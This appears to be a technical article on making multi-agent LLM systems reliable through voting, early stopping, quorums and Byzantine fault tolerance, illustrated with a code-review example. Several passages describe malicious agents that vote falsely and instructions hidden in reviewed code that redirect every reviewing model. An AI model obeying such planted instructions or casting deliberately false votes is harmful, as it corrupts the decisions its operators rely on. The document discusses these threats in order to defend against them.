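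Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to place disk 2 on disk 13, but several agents misread which end of a list represented the top of a peg and chose to move disk 13 instead. In the published samples, two of these agents chose the same wrong move but reported different resulting positions, so the exact-match rule counted them as different answers.

The right answer benefits when wrong votes are split among several answers. Li and Li prove that merging different wrong answers into one can never improve a vote of this kind, and can make it much less accurate. In their example, each call is right 30 percent of the time and gives no answer 10 percent of the time. If all the wrong calls agree, a vote among 16 calls is right in 7.4 percent of cases. If the wrong calls are spread evenly over 32 answers, the vote is right in 88.7 percent. An approve-or-reject decision has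 only one wrong answer, so the company in the running example doesn't get this benefit.

### What made the puzzle favourable

The agents did not have to work out how to solve the Towers of Hanoi, because every prompt contained the strategy. Each step was tiny, and the current position and the previous move told the agent all it needed to know about the past. Replies could match exactly, which made votes easy to count. The researchers also knew every correct move, so they could measure error rates before paying for the full run. (An ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test reliability.)

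Few tasks have all these properties. Two agents that write the same function will rarely produce identical code, so a system needs a way other than exact matching to decide whether they agree. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) lists open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks and tasks with no test of correctness for each step as cases that may not divide up this way. In a small follow-up experiment in the MAKER paper, agents split up multiplication problems themselves and judged one another's proposals. They solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication problems still have one exact answer.

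Agents in less orderly tasks can also notice and correct an error, which the formula P^s does not account for. They often fail to do so. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude examine the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

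### A puzzle on which voting fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) provides the most direct test of MAKER's approach since then. It applied one-step agents and a lead of 3 to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The agents again had the optimal strategy in their prompts. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves, less than a five-thousandth of the number in MAKER's run.

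With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method solved 76 percent of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13. It failed because o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, although its error rate on most steps was near zero. On those few steps, the wrong answer usually takes the lead, and a larger k makes the wrong decision more likely. GPT-5.2 solved 96 percent of puzzles with 16 pieces a side but none with 15, so difficulty did not simply increase with length.

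Pushkin and Abbé propose a system in which agents first take a quick vote on the next move. If the vote is not unanimous, the agents look ahead by working out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the system counts the answers until one leads by three. An agent that has to continue from a wrong move may notice the error. The method raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces from zero to 76 percent. It cannot help if the quick vote is unanimously wrong, because the system then accepts the move without looking ahead.

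The hard steps differed considerably between models, so voting across models might also help, though the study did not test this. A developer planning a long task should measure the error rate of each type of step separately. An average accuracy of 99.9 percent can hide one step that agents usually get wrong, and one such step is enough to make the whole task fail.

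## Waiting for slow agents

Even when all workers start at once, a vote that waits for everyone takes as long as its slowest worker. For the five workers in the running example, that is 22.8 seconds on average. Stopping as soon as three of them agree cuts the average to 11.8 seconds without changing any decisions.

### How long the slowest reply takes

With n workers running, the first reply arrives after 10/n seconds on average, because any of the n could finish next. Exponential reply times have no memory, so a worker who is still busy is no closer to finishing than one who has just started. After the first reply, the average wait for the next is therefore 10/(n − 1) seconds, then 10/(n − 2), and so on. The average time until the k-th of n replies is

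$$E[T_{k:n}] = 10\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-k+1}\right)$$

With five workers, the third reply arrives after 7.8 seconds, the fourth after 12.8 and the fifth after 22.8. Three workers first agree after three replies in 52.0 percent of cases, after four in 32.6 percent and after five in 15.4 percent. The average time to a decision is therefore 0.520 × 7.83 + 0.326 × 12.83 + 0.154 × 22.83 = 11.8 seconds.

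| Rule | Mean time | 99th percentile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 10.0 s | 46 s | 80.0% |
| Three workers, wait for all | 18.3 s | 57 s | 89.6% |
| Three workers, stop when two agree | 11.5 s | 46 s | 89.6% |
| Five workers, wait for all | 22.8 s | 62 s | 94.2% |
| Five workers, stop when three agree | 11.8 s | 44 s | 94.2% |
| Five workers, majority of the first three replies | 7.8 s | 22 s | 89.6% |

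Stopping when three of five workers agree takes hardly longer than asking one worker, and its 99th-percentile time is slightly shorter. The last rule in the table is even faster, but the two votes it ignores would have changed the result in 7.7 percent of cases.

Replies from copies of one model probably vary less than the example assumes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the extra latency of waiting for five parallel samples at about 47 percent, compared with 128 percent in the example. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2025), in *Balancing Information Accuracy and Response Timeliness in Networked LLMs*, use a model that can match this figure. Each reply takes a fixed time t plus an exponential delay with mean 1/μ, so waiting for all m workers takes

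$$t + \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If about 6.3 of the 10 seconds are fixed, waiting for all five workers takes 14.7 seconds, and stopping when three agree takes 10.6. Early stopping then saves a little over a quarter of the time, instead of about half.

### Sending the same request twice

Dean and Barroso describe another remedy, the hedged request, in *The Tail at Scale*. A system sends a request to one server and, if no reply has come after a short delay, sends a copy to a second server. It uses the first reply and cancels the other request. If the delay equals the 95th percentile of normal reply times, only about 5 percent of requests need a copy.

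In one Google benchmark, a program read 1,000 values from a database spread over 100 servers. Hedging after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th percentile of the total time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2 percent more requests.

Hedging helps much less in the running example. Starting a second worker at the 95th percentile, 30 seconds, would cut the 99th percentile from 46 seconds to 38 and the mean from 10 to 9.75. Google's gain was larger because a server that had not replied within 10 milliseconds was usually held up by something unrelated to the request, such as another job on the same machine, so a copy sent elsewhere came back quickly. An agent may also be slow because a code change is hard to judge, and then the second worker is likely to be slow too. A company can check how often this happens by resending some slow requests and comparing the times.

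Hedging is also safest for tasks that change nothing, such as reviewing a code change. If two agents are given the same email to send or the same database edit to make, both may do it before the system cancels one of them.

### Racing whole teams

A company can also start several copies of an entire team and take the first answer. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system named M1-Parallel. Each team had a coordinator and four helpers, one each for browsing the web, reading files, writing code and running it. The teams used GPT-4o and worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools.

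Taking the first answer from three teams was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as running one team and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. With five teams, it was 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same. On the easiest tasks, the fastest of three teams took 125 seconds on average, the next 202 and the slowest 301. If the times had been exponentially distributed with the same overall mean, the fastest team would have averaged 70 seconds. The gap is further evidence that the running example exaggerates how much time racing can save.

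Zhang and colleagues also tried waiting for all three teams and having a language model read their logs and choose an answer. This solved three more of the 53 easiest tasks, five more of the 86 medium ones and one more of the 26 hardest, at 2.5 to 3.4 times the cost of one team. Extra teams can therefore improve speed or accuracy, and a company has to decide which it wants before it chooses when to stop.

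Asking the teams for different plans did not help. On the easiest tasks, plans generated independently from the same prompt were faster and solved more, possibly because some of the deliberately different plans contained unnecessary steps.

### Combining results through a hierarchy

A program can count votes almost instantly, but combining longer pieces of work can take much more time, for example when agents pick the best of 56 candidate fixes for a bug by comparing them two at a time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studied this kind of problem in firms. He modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and measured efficiency by the number of managers and the delay before a decision takes effect.

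In Radner's fastest arrangement, every manager starts with an equal share of the items and reduces it to one. Half of the managers then pass their result to a colleague, who compares it with their own. The remaining managers pair up again, and this continues until one is left. For N items and P managers, the delay is

$$\frac{N}{P} + \log_2 P$$

steps, according to Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*. Eight agents need 7 + 3 = 10 steps for 56 fixes, while one agent needs 56. At 10 seconds per step, that is 100 seconds instead of more than nine minutes, although random reply times would add some waiting at each handover.

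An ordinary hierarchy is slower because its senior members sit idle while the lowest level works. In Radner's arrangement, everyone starts on the raw inputs, and the top manager ends up with direct subordinates of different ranks. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, explains that parallel work reduces delay but uses more resources, because managers must read one another's messages. Here the eight agents use 63 agent-steps in total, and the lone agent uses 56. Adding agents eventually stops reducing the delay, and with 64 fixes, 32 agents and 64 agents both need seven steps.

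Schulte and Grüner extend the model to agents who make mistakes. The table applies their formulas to the 56 fixes, assuming that agents pick the worse of two fixes in 20 percent of comparisons.

| Arrangement | Steps | Best fix chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56 | 7.1% |
| Seven agents in a balanced tree, two subordinates per superior | 18 | 17.5% |
| One coordinator and seven helpers | 15 | 19.3% |
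| Eight agents in Radner's arrangement | 10 | 23.5% |

The fastest arrangement, Radner's, is also the most accurate. A lone agent compares its current favourite with every remaining fix, so a good fix that comes up early must win dozens of comparisons, any of which could wrongly eliminate it. In Radner's arrangement, no fix goes through more than nine comparisons. Schulte and Grüner prove that this arrangement is more accurate than the balanced tree and the single coordinator for every error rate they consider.

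However, the model assumes that every comparison is equally error-prone. Agents are probably better at telling an excellent fix from a terrible one than at choosing between two good ones, as Schulte and Grüner acknowledge. If so, an early mistake will often replace the best fix with one nearly as good, so the chance of finding the best fix understates the quality of the result.

### Aegean

Speed can vary far more between different models than between copies of one model. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the reply times of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 working together in rounds.

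| Questions | Fastest reply | Middle reply | Slowest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

The slowest model took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50 percent of the grade-school rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42 percent, so removing one slow model would not solve the problem.

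Ruan and colleagues therefore built Aegean, a system that acts on a quorum, the number of replies a system requires before it goes on. With three agents and a quorum of two, each round lasts only as long as the middle reply. Aegean works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, sends the task to all agents, and each sends back an answer with its reasoning.
2. When a quorum of answers has arrived, the leader sends them to every agent.
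3. Each agent reads them and returns a revised answer, and the leader again waits only for a quorum.
4. The leader checks whether at least α agents gave the same answer, and whether that answer has now had this support for β rounds in a row. If so, Aegean returns the answer and cancels any agents still running. Otherwise it starts another round.

By default, there are three agents, α and β are both 2, and Aegean runs for at most five rounds. In the paper's example, the right answer is 13 and the agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, two of them answer 13, so Aegean ends the count for 17 and starts one for 13 at one. When 13 keeps its majority in the next round, Aegean returns it.

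On grade-school mathematics, accepting an answer the first time two agents agreed (β = 1) took 4.8 seconds and gave the right answer 85 percent of the time. Requiring agreement in two rounds raised accuracy to about 98 percent, and requiring more rounds took longer without improving accuracy further.

Aegean cut average latency by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with a system that waited for every agent in every round, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that system's. The largest drop in accuracy, from 49.5 to 47 percent, was on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The accuracy figures are hard to compare across experiments, though. The mixed team solved 60 percent of the AIME problems, while five copies of Qwen3-8B, one of the models available to the team, solved 95.8 percent in a separate test.

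### Testing Aegean's guarantee

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean's answers never get worse from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent that reads several answers will always produce one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this assumption by having a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a much stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, read each other's answers, and concluded that the results support it.

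The paper's own figures contradict this assumption. On the AIME problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 3 percent to 54.4 percent, but DeepSeek-R1's answers were right 70 percent of the time. If the assumption held, Llama would have reached at least 70 percent. The test had 90 cases, so Llama must have read a right answer and returned a wrong one at least 14 times.

On general knowledge, Llama rose from 43 to 79 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 62 to 63. If Llama reached 79 percent by choosing the better of the two answers, then DeepSeek-R1, which had the same two answers, failed to choose the better one in about one case in six.

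The proof that Aegean will produce an answer does not depend on this assumption, and neither do the measured speed and accuracy. But a company should not rely on the guarantee of quality. The stability rule offers some protection by filtering out brief agreements, but a wrong answer that persuades the other agents will also be stable.

### When the servers are busy

The times given so far assume that a worker is free to start immediately. Extra replies use capacity, so requesting them can speed up an idle system but slow down a busy one.

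Suppose the company has five workers, each with its own queue, and 4.5 changes arrive per minute at random. If one worker judges each change, every worker is busy 15 percent of the time. If all five judge every change and finish their work, that share rises to 75 percent. The mean time for a reply, including the wait in the queue, is

$$T = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where s is the 10 seconds of work and ρ is the share of time a worker is busy. It rises from 10/0.85 = 11.8 seconds to 10/0.25 = 40. (That 11.8 also appeared in the first table is a coincidence.) If the five queues were independent, three agreeing votes would take about 47 seconds. Going from one worker to the five-worker vote therefore costs less than 2 seconds on an idle system but about 35 seconds on this one. The pool can also handle at most 6 changes a minute with five replies each, compared with 30 with one.

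The formula also shows when duplicate requests save time. The company could send every request to two workers and use the first reply, but let both finish. If the queues are again independent, the mean time is then 5/(1 − 2ρ) seconds instead of 10/(1 − ρ). This is shorter only if the workers were busy less than a third of the time before duplication. If they were busy 40 percent of the time, duplication raises the mean from 17 seconds to 25.

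In the running example, cancelling the remaining workers once three agree cuts the load from 75 to 54 percent. Each completed reply uses 10 seconds of worker time on average, however many workers run side by side, so a vote uses 36 worker-seconds instead of 50. Real savings are likely to be smaller, because when reply times are similar, the cancelled workers have already done most of their work. Even with cancellation, the three racing teams in M1-Parallel cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much as one team, whereas racing would have added no cost if completion times had been exponentially distributed.

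Queueing also explains much of Aegean's largest speed-up, a factor of 20. That speed-up was measured with AIME problems arriving at one per second, the highest rate in the test. Aegean took 325 seconds, and a rival system with up to six rounds took 6,571. When limited to four rounds, the rival took 937 seconds, only 2.9 times as long as Aegean. Aegean reduced token use on these problems by a factor of only 1.3, but near full capacity a small reduction in work greatly shortens the queue. By the formula above, reducing the load from 95 percent to 73 percent cuts the mean time from 200 seconds to 37. When Ruan and colleagues used commercial models at a moderate request rate, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast as the rival. That range is a better guide for a company that buys its replies from a large provider.

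Zhang and colleagues met the same limit when they ran a model on their own hardware. Their single graphics processor lacked the memory to run three teams at once, so the requests queued. They therefore estimated this model's speed-up of 1.5 to 2.2 from separate runs, and a company with the same equipment would not have achieved it.

Turkmen and colleagues use their model to find the team size that best balances accuracy against time. Delay grows with the logarithm of the team's size while accuracy levels off, so beyond some size the delay from adding another worker outweighs the gain in accuracy. In a simulation with workers who were right 70 to 80 percent of the time, the best size was 21, and it fell to 11 when time counted four times as much.

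These sizes are probably far too large for most companies. The model assumes independent errors, but when workers share errors, votes after the third add little. The model also leaves out the delay caused by larger teams occupying more servers, and it drops requests that arrive during another decision instead of queuing them.

### Whether quick replies are worse

Some rules for stopping early could favour quick wrong answers over slow right ones. Taking the majority of the first three replies from five workers carries this risk, because the last two replies could have changed the result. Stopping only when three of the five agree always gives the same result as the full vote, even if the slower workers are more accurate.

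Suppose wrong replies in the running example take 5 seconds on average and right ones 11.25, so the overall mean is still 10. The accuracy of a majority vote among the first three replies then falls from 89.6 to 82.8 percent. If right replies instead take 8 seconds and wrong ones 18, it rises to 95.0 percent, slightly better than the full vote of five, which stays at 94.2 percent in both cases.

When a model answers the same question several times, its quicker answers tend to be better. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models. With the largest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the answer with the shortest reasoning was right on 83.3 percent of competition mathematics problems, compared with 78.2 percent for a random answer and 58.9 percent for the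 one with the longest reasoning. The comparison excluded answers cut off at the length limit, so they cannot explain the difference. The answer with the shortest reasoning beat a random one in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though three of the four benchmarks had only 30 questions each.

Hassid and colleagues turned this into a rule of starting several attempts, stopping when three have finished, and taking a majority vote among them. This was up to 33 percent faster than waiting for every attempt and consistently more accurate for the same compute. Taking only the first answer worked well with few attempts, but with more attempts, a majority vote among all of them did better for three of the four models.

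The result does not justify the same short deadline for every question. Harder questions still need longer reasoning, so a fixed deadline would mostly cut off work on those. Reply time also depends on more than reasoning length, and an answer that is late because its server was busy is no more likely to be wrong.

When a team mixes different models, the faster replies are often worse. Turkmen and colleagues tested seven small models on true-or-false questions. Flan-T5-XL replied in 0.35 seconds and averaged 62 percent accuracy, while Qwen3-8B took 11.89 seconds and averaged 83 percent, the best of the seven. A team that always used the first three replies would never count Qwen3-8B's vote. In Aegean's test of five different models on olympiad problems, accepting the first answer took 17 seconds and was almost never right. Waiting for three matching answers took 1,346 seconds and raised accuracy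 to about 43 percent.

Research on how people and animals decide suggests another reason for caution. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (2024) models large groups whose members gather evidence independently until they are sure enough to choose. The members with the strongest initial leaning decide first, whichever option is right, while the last to decide choose as if they had started without one. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) finds that when members have some evidence in common, the earliest decisions rest mainly on that evidence.

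Something similar could happen in code review if the first workers to approve a change relied mostly on its author's description and the slower ones had tested the code. Neither model involves language models, so this possibility still needs testing. In one example from M1-Parallel, a team looking up the birthplaces of American presidents noticed that its searches had become long and repetitive, stopped early and gave a wrong answer.

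*MARS* (2026) describes how to stop early without ignoring the slow workers. At set points, the method collects the current answer from each attempt still running, and it stops when the full vote is unlikely to give a different result. It is designed to match the full vote with high probability, so it will also repeat most of that vote's mistakes.

A company that wants to use the first few replies can test the rule on past changes by recording each verdict and its arrival time. It should compare early and late verdicts on the same change, because hard changes take longer and would otherwise make slow workers look worse than they are. It should make this comparison separately for good and bad changes.

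## Allowing for agents that crash or send false reports

The voting rules so far assume that one reliable program counts the votes and that every worker reports its real verdict. But the machine running this program can fail, so a company may keep the record of decisions on several machines, which must agree on what the team decided. A worker may also send false reports, for example because an attacker has hidden instructions in the code it reviews.

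Researchers in distributed computing distinguish two kinds of fault. A member that crashes stops replying, but whatever it sent before was correct. A member with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a battle plan when some of them are traitors.

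### How many members agreement needs

Let f be the largest number of faulty members that a system must survive. The system needs 2f + 1 members if faulty members only crash, and 3f + 1 if they may do anything. Both numbers follow from how much quorums overlap. A system of n members can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f may never come.

Suppose at most one member can fail (f = 1), and only by crashing. In a team of two, each member must be able to decide alone in case the other crashes. If the connection between them breaks, one may therefore approve a change while the other rejects it. In a team of three, the quorum is two, and any two pairs share a member. If A and B approve a change and A then crashes, B can still tell C what they decided.

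Now suppose one member may lie. With three members the quorum is still two, so A and B can form one quorum and B and C another, with only B in common. If B is the liar, it can support approval when talking to A and rejection when talking to C, and A and C will record opposite decisions. With four members the quorum is three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of them is honest and won't support two opposite decisions.

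Any two quorums of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. If members can only crash, this overlap must contain at least one member, so n ≥ 2f + 1. If members may also send false reports, it must contain at least f + 1 members, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

Lamport and colleagues explain the three-member failure differently. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants. One receives "attack", but the other tells him the order was "retreat". He can't know whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, because each lieutenant can then take the majority of what he has heard.

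Signatures that nobody can forge also solve the problem, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order. Agreement is then possible with any number of traitors, but only if messages arrive within a known time, so that a missing message shows that something has failed. If delays have no known limit, a system needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures (Castro and Liskov, 1999, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*). The system can't tell a member that will never reply from one that is slow, so it may go on without honest members while some of those that replied are lying.

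### What the stronger guarantee costs

Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, compares a protocol for each kind of fault. In the crash protocol, a leader sends each request to the other members, waits for f of them to confirm that they have recorded it, and replies to the client. Nobody needs to check the leader, because a leader that can only crash never lies. Castro and Liskov's protocol for Byzantine faults has to check it:

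1. The client sends a request to the leader.
2. The leader gives the request a number and sends both to the other members.
3. Each of those members tells all the others which request it received under that number.
4. A member that finds 2f matching reports, its own included, tells all the others that it is ready to commit.
5. A member with 2f + 1 such messages carries out the request and replies to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 members have sent it.

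The third step exposes a leader that sends different requests to different members. The fourth keeps the decision in force if the members later replace the leader, which they do when it stalls for too long.

| Faults to survive | Members | Message delays | Messages per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One crash | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| One Byzantine fault | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| Two crashes | 5 | 4 | 10 |
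| Two Byzantine faults | 7 | 5 | 92 |

The crash protocol sends 2n messages. The Byzantine protocol sends 2n² − n + 1, because members write to all their colleagues twice. An optimisation reduces its five delays to four. The 1982 algorithm without signatures needs even more communication as f grows. It takes f + 1 rounds, and passing on a single order takes 9 messages among four generals and 156 among seven, unless the generals combine messages.

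In Castro and Liskov's tests, replication across four machines increased the time for an operation that did nothing from 0.82 to 3.35 milliseconds and made a file-system benchmark take 26 percent longer. A few milliseconds hardly matter when an agent takes 10 seconds, as long as ordinary code exchanges the messages. If the agents had to read and write the messages, each round of waiting for three of four replies would add 10.8 seconds in the running example.

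The protocol also requires healthy members to produce the same result from the same input, which agents often don't. Where values may differ, Castro and Liskov have the leader collect 2f + 1 proposals. The members agree on that list, and each applies the same fixed rule to it, such as taking the median. A company can handle verdicts the same way if agents supply the list and ordinary code applies the acceptance threshold.

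### When everyone agrees on a wrong answer

These protocols guarantee that members agree, but the answer they agree on can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device supplies a meaningless value, their algorithm only ensures that every processor uses the same value. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an equivalent case in which several agents review a request to give a service account write access to a live system. All follow the protocol and sign their votes, yet a quorum approves a change that breaks a security boundary. This is more likely when honest agents share errors.

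Suppose four workers from the running example vote and three must approve. If all are honest and err independently, they approve 2.7 percent of bad changes and reject 18.1 percent of good ones. If one worker is malicious and always votes for the wrong verdict, two honest mistakes are enough to approve a bad change, which happens 10.4 percent of the time. One honest mistake is enough to reject a good change, which happens 48.8 percent of the time. With 10 percent of changes bad and a false acceptance 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, the malicious worker raises the loss per 1,000 changes from 217 units to 647, more than the 580 units lost if a single honest worker decided alone. The protocol still works as intended, because the members agree on what was decided each time.

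In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness they found in their own protocol. Five honest agents judged the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three judged that it supported the claim. Two malicious agents sided with the three, which tied the vote. The tie-break rule happened to favour "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. They now require a lead of at least one vote.

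### Leaving agents to reach agreement themselves

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that agents told to talk until they agree, without the protocol, often fail to do so even when all of them are honest. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. In every round, agents sent each other a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

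In 600 runs without faulty agents, only 41.6 percent ended in valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded 46.6 percent of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3 percent. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, compared with 15.8 percent for Qwen3-8B, but its success rate dropped from 75.4 to 59.1 percent when the prompt warned that there might be malicious agents. A simple program would succeed every time, for example by having every member adopt the smallest number.

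Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones using Qwen3-14B. The groups reached agreement less often, and most that failed ran out of time instead of settling on an invalid value. This result partly reflects the instructions, which told the malicious agents to prevent agreement and counted running out of time as a win. The experiment didn't test attackers who want a particular bad change approved, who would behave differently.

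*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) adds a classical filter to a similar game. Before an agent sees the others' numbers, a program removes the B highest and the B lowest, where B is the number of malicious agents. The 15 honest agents all used the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and they succeeded if they all agreed on a number, whatever it was.

| Malicious agents | Honest agents agree, no filter | Honest agents agree, with filter |
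|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | not used |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the filter made a similar difference at most of the other settings. However, the attack suited the filter unusually well, because the malicious agents had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the range, which are the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it.

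Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a filter on questions that have correct answers. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the other agents' answers, drops up to F of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The rival method, CP-WBFT, relies on agents' self-reported confidence, so the malicious agents claimed to be certain. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents when all seven agents could talk to each other.

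| Mathematics questions | Team | Before talking | After CP-WBFT | After Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 malicious | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 4 Qwen3-4B, 2 Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1 malicious | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| HMMT-25 | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 malicious | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The filter clearly limits the damage, and it also worked in a test with nine agents. It is less clear whether the agents should have exchanged answers at all. On HMMT-25, a student competition, four of the seven agents were right on every question before they exchanged answers. A plain majority vote on those first answers would have scored 100 percent with 7 model calls. Self-Anchored Consensus uses n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, or 91 here.

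### How a filter removes a correct answer

Trimming the highest and lowest values works if extreme values are usually false. Suppose five workers estimate how many customers a change will affect and answer 20, 20, 30, 30 and 5,000. The last worker is right, because only it noticed that the billing system also uses the code being changed. A filter set for one faulty worker removes the 5,000 and one of the 20s, so a later vote among the remaining values can't choose the right answer.

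Such a filter discards 2f values even if no agent is faulty. When Anand and Pappas set their filter to handle six malicious agents but included none, it removed 12 numbers from honest agents in every round, yet the agents agreed in all ten runs. The loss was harmless because no number in that game was better than another, whereas in most real tasks some answers are better than others.

Filters that score answers can make the same mistake for a different reason. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, drop them and stay wrong.

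Written explanations are harder to filter because honest agents word them so differently. Xu and colleagues converted explanations into vectors and used the angle between two vectors to measure how much the texts differed. Their filter accepted explanations within 37 degrees of the group's centre. One in ten honest explanations lay more than 57 degrees away, while 90 percent of the attacks designed to evade the filter passed. A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers twentyfold, and the attacks then stood out. A company using such a filter should therefore have agents fill in fixed fields. This removes differences in wording, but a correct verdict that only one agent reaches will still look like an outlier.

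### When timeouts are enough

A company that runs its own agents and trusts the program that counts their votes doesn't need a Byzantine protocol. Each worker sends one verdict to the program, so no worker can send conflicting verdicts to the others. A timeout deals with workers that crash or stall, which are the only faults Aegean handles. If the program itself has to survive a crash, three machines running a crash-tolerant protocol are enough.

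A worker that exceeds a timeout may be slow rather than crashed. In the running example, 5 percent of healthy workers exceed a 30-second limit. Asking a replacement is safer than expelling the slow worker for good. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker who can slow down honest members could otherwise get them removed one by one.

With a trusted counter, a lying worker can only add a wrong vote, and the company can adjust the threshold to allow for that. Suppose an attacker controls one of five workers and makes it approve everything. Under the 3 of 5 rule, a change then needs only two honest approvals, and the loss per 1,000 changes rises from 168 units to 386. The 4 of 5 rule is now better, with a loss of 217.

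This calculation assumes that the attacker controls only one worker. Castro and Liskov recommend giving members different software and administrators, so that one attack doesn't succeed against all of them. Instructions hidden in a code change reach every worker that reads it, and copies of one model are likely to react the same way. If all five obey, neither a stricter threshold nor a Byzantine protocol helps.

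Timeouts also miss messages that arrive incomplete. In a study of more than 29,000 runs, *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents. About 21 percent of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of a problem, and the figure was 76 percent when part of a message's content was missing. A program can catch some of these cases by rejecting any message that lacks a required field.

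It also helps if agents can get the same evidence in another way. When messages failed, flat teams, which often had a second route to the evidence, still completed 53 percent of their tasks, while teams that passed work along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3 percent. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5 percent. In code review, a worker should therefore be able to open the original change as well as a colleague's summary of it.

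A Byzantine protocol is worth using when no single party can be trusted to keep the count. Four banks that each run a reviewing agent and a copy of the record could agree on every decision even if one bank cheated, but three banks could not guarantee agreement in that case.

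## Deciding whether agents should discuss before voting

A discussion round can correct workers' mistakes or spread them, and the team has to wait for a second set of replies. In the running example, five workers who vote without discussion need 11.8 seconds on average if the vote stops once three agree. If they discuss first, all five must answer before the discussion can start, which takes 22.8 seconds. The vote then takes another 11.8, for a total of 34.6 seconds, nearly three times as long. The second set of replies also costs more than the first, because each worker has to read the other four answers.

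The round may also spoil more answers than it corrects. Let p be the workers' accuracy before the discussion, c the chance that a wrong worker switches to the right answer, and s the chance that a right worker abandons it. Accuracy afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)\,c$$

which is higher than p only if c/s is greater than p/(1 − p). For workers who are right 80 percent of the time, that ratio is 4. If one right worker in ten gives in, the discussion has to correct 40 percent of the wrong ones just to break even. For workers who are right 95 percent of the time, the ratio is 19.

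### Facts that only one agent knows

The best case for discussion is what psychologists call a hidden profile. Each member of a group knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, as well as something the others don't know. The right choice becomes clear only when they put these facts together. Suppose one worker sees that a code change deletes the backup copy of some customer records, and another sees in the maintenance schedule that the main copy will move to a new server that night. Either fact alone looks harmless, so both workers approve the change, and no voting rule would stop it except one that rejects everything.

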